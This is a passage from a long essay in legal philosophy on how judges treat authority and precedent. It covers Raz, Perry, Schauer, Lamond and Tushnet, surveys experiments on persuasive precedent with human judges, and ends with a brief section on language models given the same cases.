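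The judge defers so that other people can plan, and she should set the threshold with that in mind. This differs from Raz's reason for obeying an authority, because she has no grounds for thinking that she judged better last year than she does now. A long line of decisions deserves a higher threshold than one recent case. A rule about contracts deserves a higher threshold than a rule about accidents, because people rely on contract rules when they make agreements but don't plan to have accidents. Perry adds that if several earlier judges independently disagreed with her, their disagreement is some evidence that she is wrong. It is weaker evidence if they were following one another, as judges in a system of precedent often do.

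In a system with many courts, Perry gives lower courts higher thresholds and forbids them to overrule the courts above them. He accepts that this prohibition is exclusionary. His argument is mainly about the highest court, where judges are free to reconsider the merits.

Perry's evidence comes largely from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In some cases its judges said they would overrule an earlier decision only if it was "clearly wrong", which suggests a threshold of confidence. In another they wanted "a very good reason", which suggests extra weight. A 1938 judgment combined the two, allowing the court to overturn a long line of decisions "only in plain cases where serious inconvenience or injustice would follow". None of these phrases resembles a list of permitted reasons. Perry also notes that lawyers describe precedents as more or less settled and carrying more or less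 weight, which would be odd if a precedent either excluded other reasons or had no force.

From 1898 until 1966 the House of Lords held that it could not overrule its own decisions, so judges can evidently treat precedents as Raz describes. Perry can explain this rule as the highest possible threshold for overruling a precedent, and he quotes Lord Devlin, a former member of the court, who called it "utterly antagonistic to the spirit of the common law". The judges abandoned the rule because they had come to think it was a mistake. That supports Perry's view of how judges should reason, but it also shows that his account describes a practice that courts chose when they could have chosen another.

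Raz might reply that common-law rules can bind citizens even if the highest court is free to change them. Parliament can repeal any statute, yet people have to obey the statute until it does. Perry answers that Parliament normally changes the law for the future, whereas a court that revises a common-law rule usually applies the new version to the dispute before it, which concerns things people have already done. A citizen therefore can't be sure that a court will judge her by the existing rule. She can use the rule to predict what the court will probably decide, and weigh that prediction with her other reasons.

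Perry limits this conclusion to judge-made law, and mainly to private disputes. He thinks Raz's account suits criminal law and statutes well, and that a court's order binds the parties to the case. So if a court ordered the charity to pay for the licence, the treasurer would have to pay. If the court had instead ruled on a similar deed belonging to another charity, Perry would want the treasurer to treat the decision as a strong indication of how judges would read his own charity's deed.

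### What officials demand and how citizens respond

Raz holds that law by its nature claims legitimate authority, meaning roughly that courts and other officials claim it in the law's name. He also holds that authority consists in giving people preemptive reasons, so it seems to follow that law claims to give such reasons. Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, denies that this follows. Someone can claim that a glass contains water without claiming that it contains hydrogen and oxygen, although water consists of both. Similarly, an official can claim a right to control what people do without claiming anything about which reasons they may act on.

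Ehrenberg thinks that officials mostly don't care why people comply with a directive. A police officer who sends drivers on a detour may mention that there are roadworks ahead, but she doesn't mind whether they turn off to avoid the roadworks, to avoid a fine or because she told them to, so long as they turn off. Ehrenberg also appeals to the necessity defence, which in some legal systems excuses a person who broke the law to prevent something worse. He argues that a court that accepts this defence lets the defendant's own reasons prevail over the directive, possibly including reasons that the legislature had considered and rejected.

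Raz can answer that a legal system that allows the defence limits the scope of its directives but still excludes the reasons within that scope. A court that hears a plea of necessity will still refuse to hear a driver argue that the speed limit is too low. The example of the glass is harder to answer, but it shows only that officials need not claim preemption. Ehrenberg acknowledges this when he calls this part of his case a "half argument". He also accepts most of Raz's theory. He agrees that people who accept a law's authority let it preempt their contrary reasons, and he hopes to make the theory easier to accept by making the law less demanding.

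In *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* (2018), Gur rejects both Raz's model and the view that people should simply weigh the law with everything else. People who decide case by case whether to obey tend to favour themselves. A driver who is late for work, for example, is likely to overrate her skill and underrate the danger of speeding. Gur concludes that people under a reasonably just legal system have reason to acquire a settled disposition to obey it. This disposition restrains the driver when she is tempted to speed, but it doesn't remove her other reasons, and it can give way if the law requires something terrible.

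Raz could accept much of this, since he too defends authority partly as a remedy for bias, and someone who accepts exclusionary reasons will usually be disposed to obey. He could add that a disposition explains why the driver waits at the empty crossroads without showing that she is right to wait. It may be good for her to be disposed to stop at red lights even if stopping at this one is pointless. Gur has the advantage in extreme cases, where he can say that strong enough reasons overcame the disposition. Raz must say that those reasons were never within the directive's scope, or that the authority was not legitimate.

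Gur also doubts that Raz has fully reconciled authority with autonomy. He argues that even if the service conception answers Wolff, one aspect of a person's autonomy has to give way to another. A treasurer, for instance, uses his judgement to choose his lawyer carefully, but stops acting on his own judgement when he reads the deed.

### When a heavy weight differs from exclusion

If the treasurer gives the lawyer's view enormous weight, he will nearly always act as he would if he treated it as final, but he will spend his time differently. Because he is still weighing it against other reasons, he has reason to listen to any new argument about the founders' intentions, and a school that wants money has reason to keep sending him arguments.

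Giving the lawyer's answer great weight can also make him more obedient than exclusion would. Suppose the charity needs the money to repair a dangerous playground. He asked the lawyer only what the deed means, so on Raz's account her answer excludes his doubts about the word "equipment" and has no bearing on the playground. If he instead treats her "yes" as a very strong reason to pay for the licence, it may outweigh the repairs, which she never considered. To prevent this, he must give her view great weight only against his doubts about the deed. Someone who prefers weighing must therefore limit the scope of the lawyer's authority, just as Raz does.

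Perry's two alternatives can also give different results, although he thinks they work in roughly the same way. Suppose the treasurer is certain the lawyer has misread the deed, but only £20 is at stake. With a threshold, he overrules her because he is sure. If he instead gives her view a fixed amount of extra weight, he may defer to her, because £20 may not be enough to outweigh it. Now suppose he sees a one-in-three chance that she is wrong, and a wrong payment would ruin the charity. With a threshold of 90 per cent, he pays because he is not sure enough that she is wrong. With extra weight, he may well refuse, because even a discounted risk of ruin outweighs a year's software.

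## Schauer's argument that "persuasive authority" is a contradiction

Perry's argument concerns decisions from a judge's own legal system. Judges also cite foreign decisions, textbooks and law review articles. Lawyers call these sources "persuasive authority", and in his 2008 essay Schauer argues that the phrase is a contradiction. He wrote it during a dispute over whether American courts should cite foreign law. Supporters of the practice thought it harmless because American courts don't have to follow foreign ones.

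### Learning from a source and deferring to it

Schauer starts from Hart's idea of content-independence. He contrasts content-independent reasons with *substantive reasons*, which move someone only if she believes what they say.

*MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) illustrates both kinds of reason. Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, held that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer who had no contract with it. According to Schauer, Cardozo chose this rule because he thought it fairer, more efficient or otherwise better than the alternative. Judges in New York's lower courts then had to reach the same result simply because Cardozo had said so, even if they thought the rule was bad.

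Beliefs can also rest on either kind of reason. A climate scientist whose own research shows that global warming is a problem has been persuaded of it. Schauer believes it because scientists he trusts believe it, so he describes himself as persuaded only that *they* are persuaded. He learned from a book why a bridge player should usually not lead away from a king, and he can now explain why without mentioning the book. But if asked why golfers should hold the club at a certain angle, he can only answer that all the golf books he has read recommend it.

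His argument then runs as follows.

1. A judge who treats a source as an authority accepts its conclusion because of where it comes from.
2. A judge whom a source persuades accepts its conclusion because she accepts the reasons it gives.
3. If the reasons persuade her, she would have accepted them from anyone. Schauer suggests her brother-in-law, or someone in a hardware store.
4. If she defers to the source, she need not accept its reasons at all.
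5. So a judge's use of a source can be persuasion or authority, but not both at once.

This conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because Schauer allows that someone can hold a belief for both kinds of reason. The treasurer might find the lawyer's argument fairly convincing and also trust her record, and need both to be confident. Schauer can reply that these are still two separate reasons. That seems right, but a lawyer who calls a foreign judgment "persuasive authority" may mean only that it can supply either kind of reason, which is vague rather than contradictory.

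### What judges cite when they cite other courts

Schauer thinks that many, perhaps most, uses of so-called persuasive authority are really deference. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled out the death penalty for juvenile offenders. Justice Kennedy wrote that other nations were virtually unanimous on the question and referred to the "overwhelming weight of international opinion", but he did not describe the reasoning of any foreign court or government. Schauer infers that the Court was interested in other countries' practice rather than their reasons for it. He claims only that the Court used this practice to strengthen its conclusion, not that it decided the case.

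American judges refer to one another in the same way when they write of the "weight of judicial opinion" or report what "most courts have held". Sometimes a judge says that another court's reasoning persuaded her, but Schauer thinks this is much less common. He gives examples of both but doesn't attempt a count, which he considers too daunting.

*Roper* is not Schauer's clearest example. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments, and the number of countries that use a punishment arguably bears on whether it is unusual. A judge could therefore count countries without deferring to any of them. The references to what most courts have held fit Schauer's account better, because the number of courts that accept a rule of contract law does not normally help make it a good rule.

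### Mandatory, optional and prohibited sources

Schauer still needs a name for sources that a court may ignore. He adapts a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges must apply a rule whenever it covers the facts but may choose whether to apply a principle. Schauer calls a source *mandatory* if a judge must use it, *optional* if she may use or ignore it, and *prohibited* if she may not use it.

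A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers. She may use or ignore the High Court of Australia, a treatise on evidence or the *Harvard Law Review*. She may not cite astrology, the *National Enquirer* or a private conversation with her brother, and other lawyers would criticise her if she did. Schauer suggests that the boundary between permitted and prohibited sources may matter more than the boundary between mandatory and optional ones, because it determines which arguments lawyers can make.

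Calling a source optional doesn't explain why a judge would choose it. If its reasoning convinced her, she is not using it as an authority, and her citation only gives credit, as a scholar's does for a borrowed idea. Schauer would expect her to set out the reasoning and explain why it convinced her.

She may instead choose a source because she trusts it more than she trusts herself. Schauer imagines a securities case before a judge on the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. She has no duty to follow the Second Circuit, which covers another part of the country, but it is known for its expertise in securities law and she thinks her own judgement of the subject is unreliable, so she relies on its conclusions. She might do this even if she could hardly assess those conclusions, or suspected they were wrong. She is persuaded only that the Second Circuit is more reliable than she is, and she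 has to judge that without being an expert. Her deference is optional, but she accepts the Second Circuit's conclusions because of their source, and so treats it as a genuine authority.

Schauer notes that this account is similar to Raz's service conception. The Tenth Circuit judge would satisfy the normal justification thesis if she decided securities cases better by following the Second Circuit. But Schauer doesn't specify whether she sets her own doubts aside or weighs them and finds them too weak. Either counts as deferring to authority on his definition, which requires only content-independence. His "authority" therefore includes preemptive authority and source-based weight, and excludes only persuasive authority in the strict sense.

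The example also counts against the view, held by some supporters of foreign citation, that an optional source must be harmless, because a court that chooses to defer to foreign opinion is still deferring to it. Schauer suggests he may see this as more of an opportunity than a threat, but he thinks opponents such as Justice Antonin Scalia had reason to worry from their own point of view.

### Citations that only show support

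Lawyers often cite a source just to "support" a statement. By convention, one court that has said the same thing is enough, even if more courts have said the opposite. Schauer compares this to the humorist Dave Barry's catchphrase, "I am not making this up." He counts such citations as a weak form of genuine authority, since the lawyer invites the reader to find a statement slightly more plausible just because someone has made it before, though it may still be more likely wrong than right.

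A supporting citation adds more if it was hard to find. If courts have usually endorsed only one side of a legal question, a supporting case is informative. But the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that lawyers could answer many maxims for reading statutes with an opposing maxim. If most of the law is like that, a lawyer can find a citation for almost anything, and her citation shows little more than that she looked for one. Judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can find no support or argument for the result they wanted. Schauer suspects that this is rare in a legal system with so many sources.

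### How a mandatory authority can be outweighed

Schauer thinks an authority can be binding and still be overridden. Lawyers usually say that mandatory authorities are binding, and they often take this to mean that nothing can override them. In *The Questions of Authority*, Schauer (1992) gives the example of someone who promises to collect a friend's mail every day for a week. On Wednesday he can't, because he has to rush an injured relative to hospital. He still has to collect the mail on Thursday and Friday, so the emergency outweighed his promise without cancelling it.

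A statute can be outweighed in the same way. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit under the will of a man he had murdered, although the state's statute on wills, as worded, clearly entitled him to. On Schauer's account, the statute gave the judges a real reason to rule for Palmer, but the injustice of doing so gave them a stronger reason to rule against him.

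If authorities can be outweighed, we need a way to tell a weak authority from none. Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, quotes Schauer's test from another article. An obligation that can be overridden is real only if justifying an action takes a better reason than it would without the obligation. By this test, judges give precedent some authority if they keep precedents they think slightly wrong and abandon only the very bad ones, but none if they abandon every precedent they think wrong. This differs from Perry's epistemic threshold, which depends on how sure a judge is that the precedent is wrong, not on how bad it is.

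Edmundson broadly accepts the test but warns that precedent can matter even when it does not change a judge's mind. Sometimes the judge has no view about the right result, and the precedent saves her from forming one. Such a judge is closer to Raz's account than to Schauer's, because she never weighs the merits.

Schauer mentions only his affinity with Raz, but they differ over what can defeat an authority. For Raz, only reasons outside a directive's scope can count against it. Schauer does not limit which reasons can outweigh an authority, as long as they are strong enough. They would still agree about many cases. Raz could defend the court in *Riggs* by saying that the legislature had not considered murderous heirs, so its statute did not exclude the objection to letting one inherit. Schauer could defend the court even if the legislature had considered them and decided to let them inherit.

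Schauer's account is simpler in such cases but offers less guidance. It allows a judge to override a statute for a strong enough reason but doesn't specify how strong the reason must be. Raz at least tells her to find out whether she would do better by following the statute than by judging for herself. Schauer leaves that question aside because he wants to explain how authority works, whether or not it is rational for subjects to accept it.

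### How sources gain and lose authority

The status of a source can change without anyone adopting a formal rule. English courts once forbade lawyers to cite textbooks by living authors. In 1945 the House of Lords cited a work by Arthur Goodhart, who was still alive, and later courts gradually became less reluctant to do the same. Schauer points out that a judge who cites a source implies both that it is a good one and that lawyers may use sources of that type.

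An optional source can become mandatory in practice. A Tenth Circuit judge who ignored the Second Circuit in a securities case would break no rule, but other lawyers would probably find it odd. Massachusetts appeals courts have cited one handbook on evidence more than a thousand times, and Schauer thinks a lawyer would be brave or foolhardy to argue a point of evidence there without addressing it. Authority can also fade. Lawyers in Canada once found it difficult to argue a constitutional rights case without mentioning US Supreme Court decisions, but Schauer says this is no longer true. Even the Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution once carried so little authority that lawyers joked about relying on it.

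Courts sometimes try to stop a decision from acquiring authority. In *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the dispute over the 2000 presidential election, the Supreme Court tried to prevent its ruling from serving as a precedent. Schauer found that in the following eight years the Court did not cite the case, but state and lower federal courts cited it 221 times.

Schauer concludes that lawyers and judges partly determine what the law is by what they accept as a source. This explains how a source comes to have authority in fact, but not whether it deserves that authority. Judges might all cite a handbook because other judges do, without anyone checking whether it is accurate.

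### Why an authority may impose a rule that its subjects may break

In a footnote to the 2008 essay, Schauer says that it can be rational for an authority to demand deference even if it is irrational for its subjects to defer. He had argued for this *asymmetry of authority* in his 1992 lecture, where he credited conversations with the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. Alexander calls the same idea "the gap".

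In the lecture, a mother tells her son to go to bed at nine, but he wants to stay up until ten to help a friend with her homework. He takes his mother's greater experience into account and still concludes that he should help. She is equally convinced that he would do the friend little good, and that disobeying now would lead him to disobey later with less excuse. Schauer argues that, given what each believes, the boy is justified in disobeying and his mother is justified in stopping him.

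Someone who makes a general rule has to predict how often people will be right to break it. Schauer imagines 1,000 cases in which the law forbids an official to do something. Ideally, officials would break the law in 40 of them. If society lets officials judge for themselves, they break it in 100 cases, including only 30 of the 40. If society instead imprisons every official who breaks the law, they never break it.

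| Policy | Wrongly broke the law | Wrongly obeyed it | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials judge for themselves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Prison for every breach | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The threat of prison halves the number of mistakes, although it also prevents every justified breach.

Schauer calls this a crude model, partly because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose wrongly obeying the law is *c* times as bad as wrongly breaking it. The mistakes then do 70 + 10*c* units of harm if officials judge for themselves and 40*c* if they face prison, so prison is the better policy only when *c* is less than 7/3, or about 2.3. For the laws that required American judges to return escaped slaves to their owners, *c* was surely far higher. Schauer also thinks officials who were reluctant but still willing to break the law might make fewer than 40 mistakes. He thinks American society encourages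 this reluctance by punishing justified breaches lightly, if at all, and by punishing bad decisions more when they were also illegal.

His figures also pose a problem for the asymmetry. When these officials believe they should break the law, they are right only 30 times in 100. An official who knew this would have good reason to distrust her belief and obey, so it would be rational both to impose the rule and to follow it. Raz's case for authority relies on the same point. The asymmetry survives if the official doesn't know the figures, has good evidence that she judges better than her colleagues, or, like the boy, has already allowed for her own fallibility and still disagrees.

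Kendrick's *Foreword* (2026) introduces a *Virginia Law Review Online* issue in memory of Schauer, who died in 2024. In it, Alexander recalls that he and Schauer applied the asymmetry to Abraham Lincoln's rejection of *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. They thought the Supreme Court could be right, from its perspective, to demand Lincoln's obedience even though Lincoln was right, from his, to refuse it.

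In the same passage, from a 2000 article, they wrote that an authority's rules "claim absolute obedience, and not mere consideration". This seems to conflict with Schauer's later view that authorities can be outweighed. The asymmetry could reconcile the two, since an authority could demand absolute obedience from subjects who treat its rules only as strong reasons. But a legal system that enforces such demands will sometimes punish people who did the right thing, and Alexander says that neither he nor Schauer solved that problem.

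### Whether a court can keep to its own rules

In the same issue, the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet examines what happens when the court that made a rule has to uphold it. Suppose a police chief must decide whether to allow a demonstration in a park. She has first-order reasons on both sides, and those against include the disruption it would cause and the risk that hostile onlookers will turn violent. A supreme court can reverse her decision, but it doesn't have time to hear every appeal. If it keeps reversing officials who refused permits because of hostile onlookers, it may tell all officials to ignore that risk, even though it considers the risk relevant.

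Tushnet calls such instructions *second-order reasons*. They resemble Raz's exclusionary reasons, but he justifies them differently. As he reads Raz, people should follow an authority's rule because the authority is better at judging the reasons it excludes. Tushnet's court tells officials to ignore the risk of violence because it finds that they then more often reach the decisions it would have reached itself. This justification doesn't require the court to judge better than the police chief.

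Suppose that the police chief obeys the rule and grants a permit, and the city appeals. The court considers everything, including the likely violence, and concludes that she should have refused. The court could make an exception, but officials might then invent exceptions of their own, and with enough exceptions the rule would hardly constrain anyone. Or it could uphold a decision it thinks harmful to protect the rule. Tushnet thinks Justice Kennedy did something similar in *Texas v. Johnson*, a 1989 free speech case in which he accepted a result he disliked. But he doubts that most judges have the "nerves of steel" to do this more than occasionally. He concludes that the case for second-order rules is "analytically sound" but that the practice is "probably practically unsustainable".

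This complicates Schauer's asymmetry. A court may have good reason to impose a rule in advance, but when it later considers a single case on the merits, it is as tempted to depart from the rule as the official was. Tushnet admits he is relying on intuition about how often judges give in. Schauer's threshold, which would let a court uphold slightly mistaken decisions and reverse only very bad ones, may not solve this problem. In a footnote, Tushnet considers rules that officials may break for compelling reasons, but he thinks they raise no new issues. Officials would still have to decide which reasons were compelling, and the court would often disagree.

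Tushnet also questions why a supreme court should follow its own precedents. As Schauer stressed, a precedent matters only when it points to a result the judge would otherwise reject, so a court that follows it in such a case does what it believes to be worse in that case. Perry's answer was that people need to be able to predict what judges will do, and Schauer and Alexander similarly argued that a settled answer can be worth having even if it is not the best one. Tushnet doubts that precedents settle as much as this suggests. He thinks a talented judge who cares enough about a case and has enough time can always find a way through the many existing precedents to the result she prefers.

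## The defence of persuasive authority, and how judges use it

Schauer called the phrase "persuasive authority" a contradiction, but lawyers still use it, and several legal theorists think it names something real. H. Patrick Glenn, a Canadian comparative lawyer, had defined it in 1987 as authority that attracts adherence instead of obliging it. This definition fits how lawyers talk but doesn't resolve Schauer's objection, because a foreign judgment could attract a judge through its arguments or the standing of the court that gave it.

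### A ruling as evidence of the law

In 2010, Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher at Oxford, explained much persuasive authority as theoretical authority, the kind that gives people reasons for belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, he writes that a decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it give good reasons to believe it is correct in law. These circumstances include who the judges were, who argued the case, and what evidence and time the court had.

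Suppose a court in a neighbouring region, applying the same charity law, has ruled that a software licence counts as equipment. Its three senior judges spent two days hearing specialist lawyers on both sides. A local judge who has one afternoon for the same question has good reason to think they got it right, even before she reads their reasoning. If she learned instead that only one side had been argued, she would have less reason to trust the ruling, even if its wording were the same.

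A ruling with practical authority partly makes the law, so it can bind later courts even if it was wrong. But if a ruling is only evidence of the law, a judge who is certain it is wrong has no reason left to follow it.

Some legal systems officially treat earlier decisions only as evidence. Lawyers there cite cases, but a court may justify its decision only by other materials, such as legislation. Scholars often say that these courts follow precedent unofficially. In the *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Lamond suggests that the judges may instead sincerely believe that appeal courts are more likely to be right. Appeal judges tend to have more experience and time, and they sit in large groups that can pool their judgement. He finds the belief plausible in countries where people become judges straight after legal education.

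Chen and Eraslan (2016), in *Information Acquisition under Persuasive Precedent versus Binding Precedent*, build a formal model on a similar idea. A judge must permit or ban some activity, but she can learn which ruling is correct only through a costly investigation. Under persuasive precedent, a later judge may use what an earlier investigation revealed without having to follow the earlier ruling, whereas under binding precedent she must follow it. Outside the model, a judge might take another court's factual findings on trust but draw her own conclusion from them, so a single citation can involve deference on one point and persuasion on another.

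None of this refutes Schauer. The local judge trusts the ruling because of its source, just as Schauer's Tenth Circuit judge trusts the Second Circuit on securities law. Lamond renames what Schauer called "optional" authority, but he also explains what that label doesn't, namely why relying on such authority can be sensible and when a source should lose its force.

His explanation covers fewer citations than lawyers might like. A decision is evidence only about the law that the court was applying. If the High Court of Australia rules on a contract doctrine that Australia and the United States both inherited from England, an American judge may learn something about that doctrine. But the High Court's reading of the Australian Constitution is not evidence about the US one. A ruling also can't be evidence of the right answer when the law doesn't supply one. Lamond stresses that the law leaves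 some disputes open, because the arguments on each side are equal or nobody can rank them.

### Having a reason without an obligation

When the law leaves a question open, a judge may still have reasons to follow another court. Chen and Li (2018), in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, list four: treating like cases alike, making the law predictable, saving effort, and earning the public's trust by acting consistently. All four depend on another court having already decided the question, and they can apply even if the judge would have decided it differently.

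Such reasons need not amount to a duty. The legal philosopher Sebastian Lewis distinguishes having a reason to follow a precedent from having an obligation to follow it. Shecaira (2011), in *Legal Scholarship as a Source of Law*, draws a similar distinction based on how judges argue: they treat a source as mandatory if they argue as though they were obliged to use it, and as permissive if they argue as though they had good reason to. Both kinds of source supply content-independent reasons.

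Shecaira argues that courts in England, the United States, Germany, Scotland and South Africa use academic writing in this way. He quotes the Swedish legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik, who observed that a doctoral dissertation gains authority the moment its author becomes a professor. The arguments have not changed, so the extra weight must come from the author's new position.

*Reasoning with persuasive precedent* (2017) credits Schauer with some important points but criticises his account of persuasive authorities as optional. The label can misleadingly suggest that it doesn't matter whether a judge uses them. A treasurer who ignores a good lawyer's opinion breaks no duty, but he may still be acting unreasonably. Schauer could accept this, since by "optional" he means only that no rule requires a judge to use the source. Distinguishing reasons from obligations therefore improves his terminology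 but doesn't undermine his argument.

Amy Griffin, a professor of legal writing, also keeps the phrase "persuasive authority" while agreeing with him about the facts. American law students learn that a source either binds a court or counts only for the quality of its arguments. Griffin argues in *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority* that this view is wrong, because courts often cite nonbinding sources for their status. She places all legal sources on a continuum of weight. She cites Schauer and Flanders's *Toward a Theory of Persuasive Authority* (2009) against the usual view, and names Flanders as one of the few scholars to have analysed the weight of nonbinding sources.

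Griffin's continuum mostly redescribes source-based weight. It also stretches the definition of authority she takes from Raz, because a directive can replace more or fewer of someone's reasons but can't partly replace a particular reason.

### When a ruling counts only if its reasons are good

Arguments by analogy provide a stronger reply to Schauer. Lawyers who use them argue that deciding a case differently from a similar earlier one would be inconsistent. But Lamond notes that the earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the later court finds no convincing rationale for it.

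Suppose a court once allowed a charity to pay for online journals under a deed that mentioned only "books", because readers get the same text either way. The judge in the software case finds this reasoning sensible, but no more so than the opposite view. She rules for the school because a court has already taken the first view and she doesn't want to treat two similar charities differently. If her brother-in-law had made the same argument, there would have been no earlier decision to be consistent with. If the court had given a foolish reason, she would have disregarded its decision.

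In the analogy, the argument determines whether the earlier decision counts at all, so it would not help Schauer to say that the judge has two separate reasons, one from the argument and one from the court. That answer works for the treasurer who trusts both the lawyer and her argument, because each gives him some support without the other. The earlier decision's weight depends partly on its content, so it isn't content-independent, but the same content would not have been enough from just anyone. Schauer has us choose between persuasion and authority, which leaves no room for a reason that depends on both.

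This refutes the claim that the two can never work together, but it doesn't show how often they do. Much of what judges call persuasive authority may still be plain deference.

### Citations and influence

Schauer relied on judges' written opinions, which may not reveal what influenced their decisions. Shecaira warns that judges sometimes cite scholarship to suggest that they had less choice than they did. Other sources influence judges without being named in a judgment. Chen and Li describe a 2014 survey of Chinese judges, 57 of whom had considered "Guiding Cases", decisions that China's highest court publishes for lower courts to consult. Of these judges, 25 had quoted or paraphrased a Guiding Case without identifying it, and the other 32 had not explicitly referred to one.

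Wikipedia may be another hidden influence. Schauer mentioned judges' use of it as a seemingly trivial matter that raises central questions about authority. In *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues found that cases with a Wikipedia article attracted more citations, and that judges' wording resembled both the articles' own legal analysis and the passages the articles quoted. According to LawSites' *Scientists Conclude that Wikipedia Influences Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), the researchers concluded that judges sometimes defer to Wikipedia instead of applying their own expertise.

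The experiment is good evidence that Wikipedia articles influence judges, but weaker evidence that judges defer to them. An article may simply help a busy judge find a case that she then reads and assesses for herself. Or she may borrow an article's analysis because she finds it convincing, which is persuasion in Schauer's sense.

### A ruling without its reasons

Researchers can learn more by giving judges the same case and varying only the precedent. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2024) examine the psychology of nonbinding precedent in *The Psychology of Persuasive Precedent*, and Chen and Li ran an experiment on it with Chinese judges. Chinese courts have no duty to follow other courts at their own level, and judges disagree about whether to use precedent at all. In an earlier survey of 1,367 judges, almost half agreed that they "need not and should not" resort to it.

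Chen and Li collected answers from 407 judges in 2015. All of them read about a woman who had lived with her boyfriend for three months. He often assaulted her, and she stabbed him to death while he slept. China's highest court had said that a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser may receive a lighter sentence. The judges had to decide whether this provision applied and what sentence to impose.

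About half the judges, chosen at random, also read that a court in Henan province had recently been lenient in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months. They learned nothing about that court's reasons. Of those who answered the question about leniency, 161 out of 193 (83 per cent) said that the provision applied, compared with 145 out of 196 (74 per cent) among the judges who hadn't read about the Henan case. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 3 per cent of the time if the ruling had no effect. But the ruling had no detectable effect on sentence length.

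The Henan court's reasoning can't have persuaded the judges, because they never saw it. They seem instead to have given the ruling weight because of its source. Chen and Li also consider *anchoring*, the tendency to drift towards a figure one has just seen. Reading "two months" may have made three months seem long, regardless of who had mentioned it. When Chen and Li gave the same case to law students, the ruling influenced them about as much as it had influenced the judges. This is evidence against the idea that judges learn on the job to give other courts special respect, although students may learn it at law school.

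A better test would attribute the same view to different people. Chen and Li told some students that the view came from a law professor in Henan, but left those students' answers out of their analysis because the answers were meant for another study.

### Precedent against sympathy

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from an international tribunal. They wrote briefs about one easily understood question of law. They independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal characteristics that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect.

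The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. But the rate at which they upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who read only their opinions would have concluded that they were following or distinguishing precedent.

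The sample was small, though. According to Harvard Law School's listing of the article, 32 judges took part, so each group had about 16. Two groups of that size can easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points by chance, so the study would almost certainly have missed an effect of the size Chen and Li found, about nine points.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge received a precedent, from a court at the same level, that went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. The precedent had a barely detectable effect. The judges' written reasons differed between countries, but not between common-law and civil-law systems.

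*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022) reports a further experiment, in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. It found at best weak evidence that the applicable law affected their decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. So the large effect of sympathy in the war crimes case may not be typical.

These results don't show that judges ignore binding precedent. Griffin quotes a study by Stefanie Lindquist and Frank Cross, which found that a binding precedent directly on point seems largely to determine judges' decisions. They added that most important cases have no such precedent. A judge in an experiment also has no colleagues to convince and no higher court that might reverse her, so she may have less reason than usual to care about earlier decisions.

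### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. Unlike the federal judges, the model responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Law students had done the same in the experiment. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent. Posner and Saran tried prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but failed.

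In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment in which newer models received the accident case, which depended on which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

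Posner doesn't conclude that the models are better judges, because law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want students to be judges. He also doubts that a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its decision. The same doubt arises about people, because the federal judges said nothing about the defendant.

### What the experiments can distinguish

These experiments can show whether a precedent changed decisions, but not whether it replaced other reasons or was weighed against them. In Chen and Li's experiment, the Henan ruling seems to have changed about nine answers in a hundred. Perhaps nine judges in a hundred treated it as settling the question and the rest ignored it. Or perhaps every judge gave it a little weight, enough to change the answers of the nine who were most undecided.

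To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would also have to vary the strength of the opposing argument. Suppose they gave judges either a weak or a strong argument against leniency, with or without an earlier lenient ruling. The invented figures below show how many judges in a hundred might choose leniency.

| | Weak argument against | Strong argument against |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier ruling | 60 | 30 |
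| Judges weigh the ruling | 82 | 56 |
| Most judges let the ruling settle the matter | 90 | 90 |

If the judges weigh the ruling, it makes leniency more likely, but a strong argument still changes many of their minds. In this example, the ruling triples the odds of leniency whichever argument they read. If most of them let the ruling settle the matter, the strength of the argument no longer matters. In an experiment that used only the weak argument, 82 or 90 judges would be lenient, and researchers could not tell from either number how the judges had reasoned.

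Even the full table could mislead researchers. Judges who follow a ruling unless they are 90 per cent sure it is wrong, as Perry's threshold allows, would also produce the bottom row if the strong argument left them only 70 per cent sure it was wrong. So would judges who gave the ruling enormous weight. Researchers would need to try still stronger arguments and see whether the judges stopped following the ruling. If the judges did stop, Raz could reply that obvious mistakes lie outside the ruling's authority, so the results might not decide between him and Perry.

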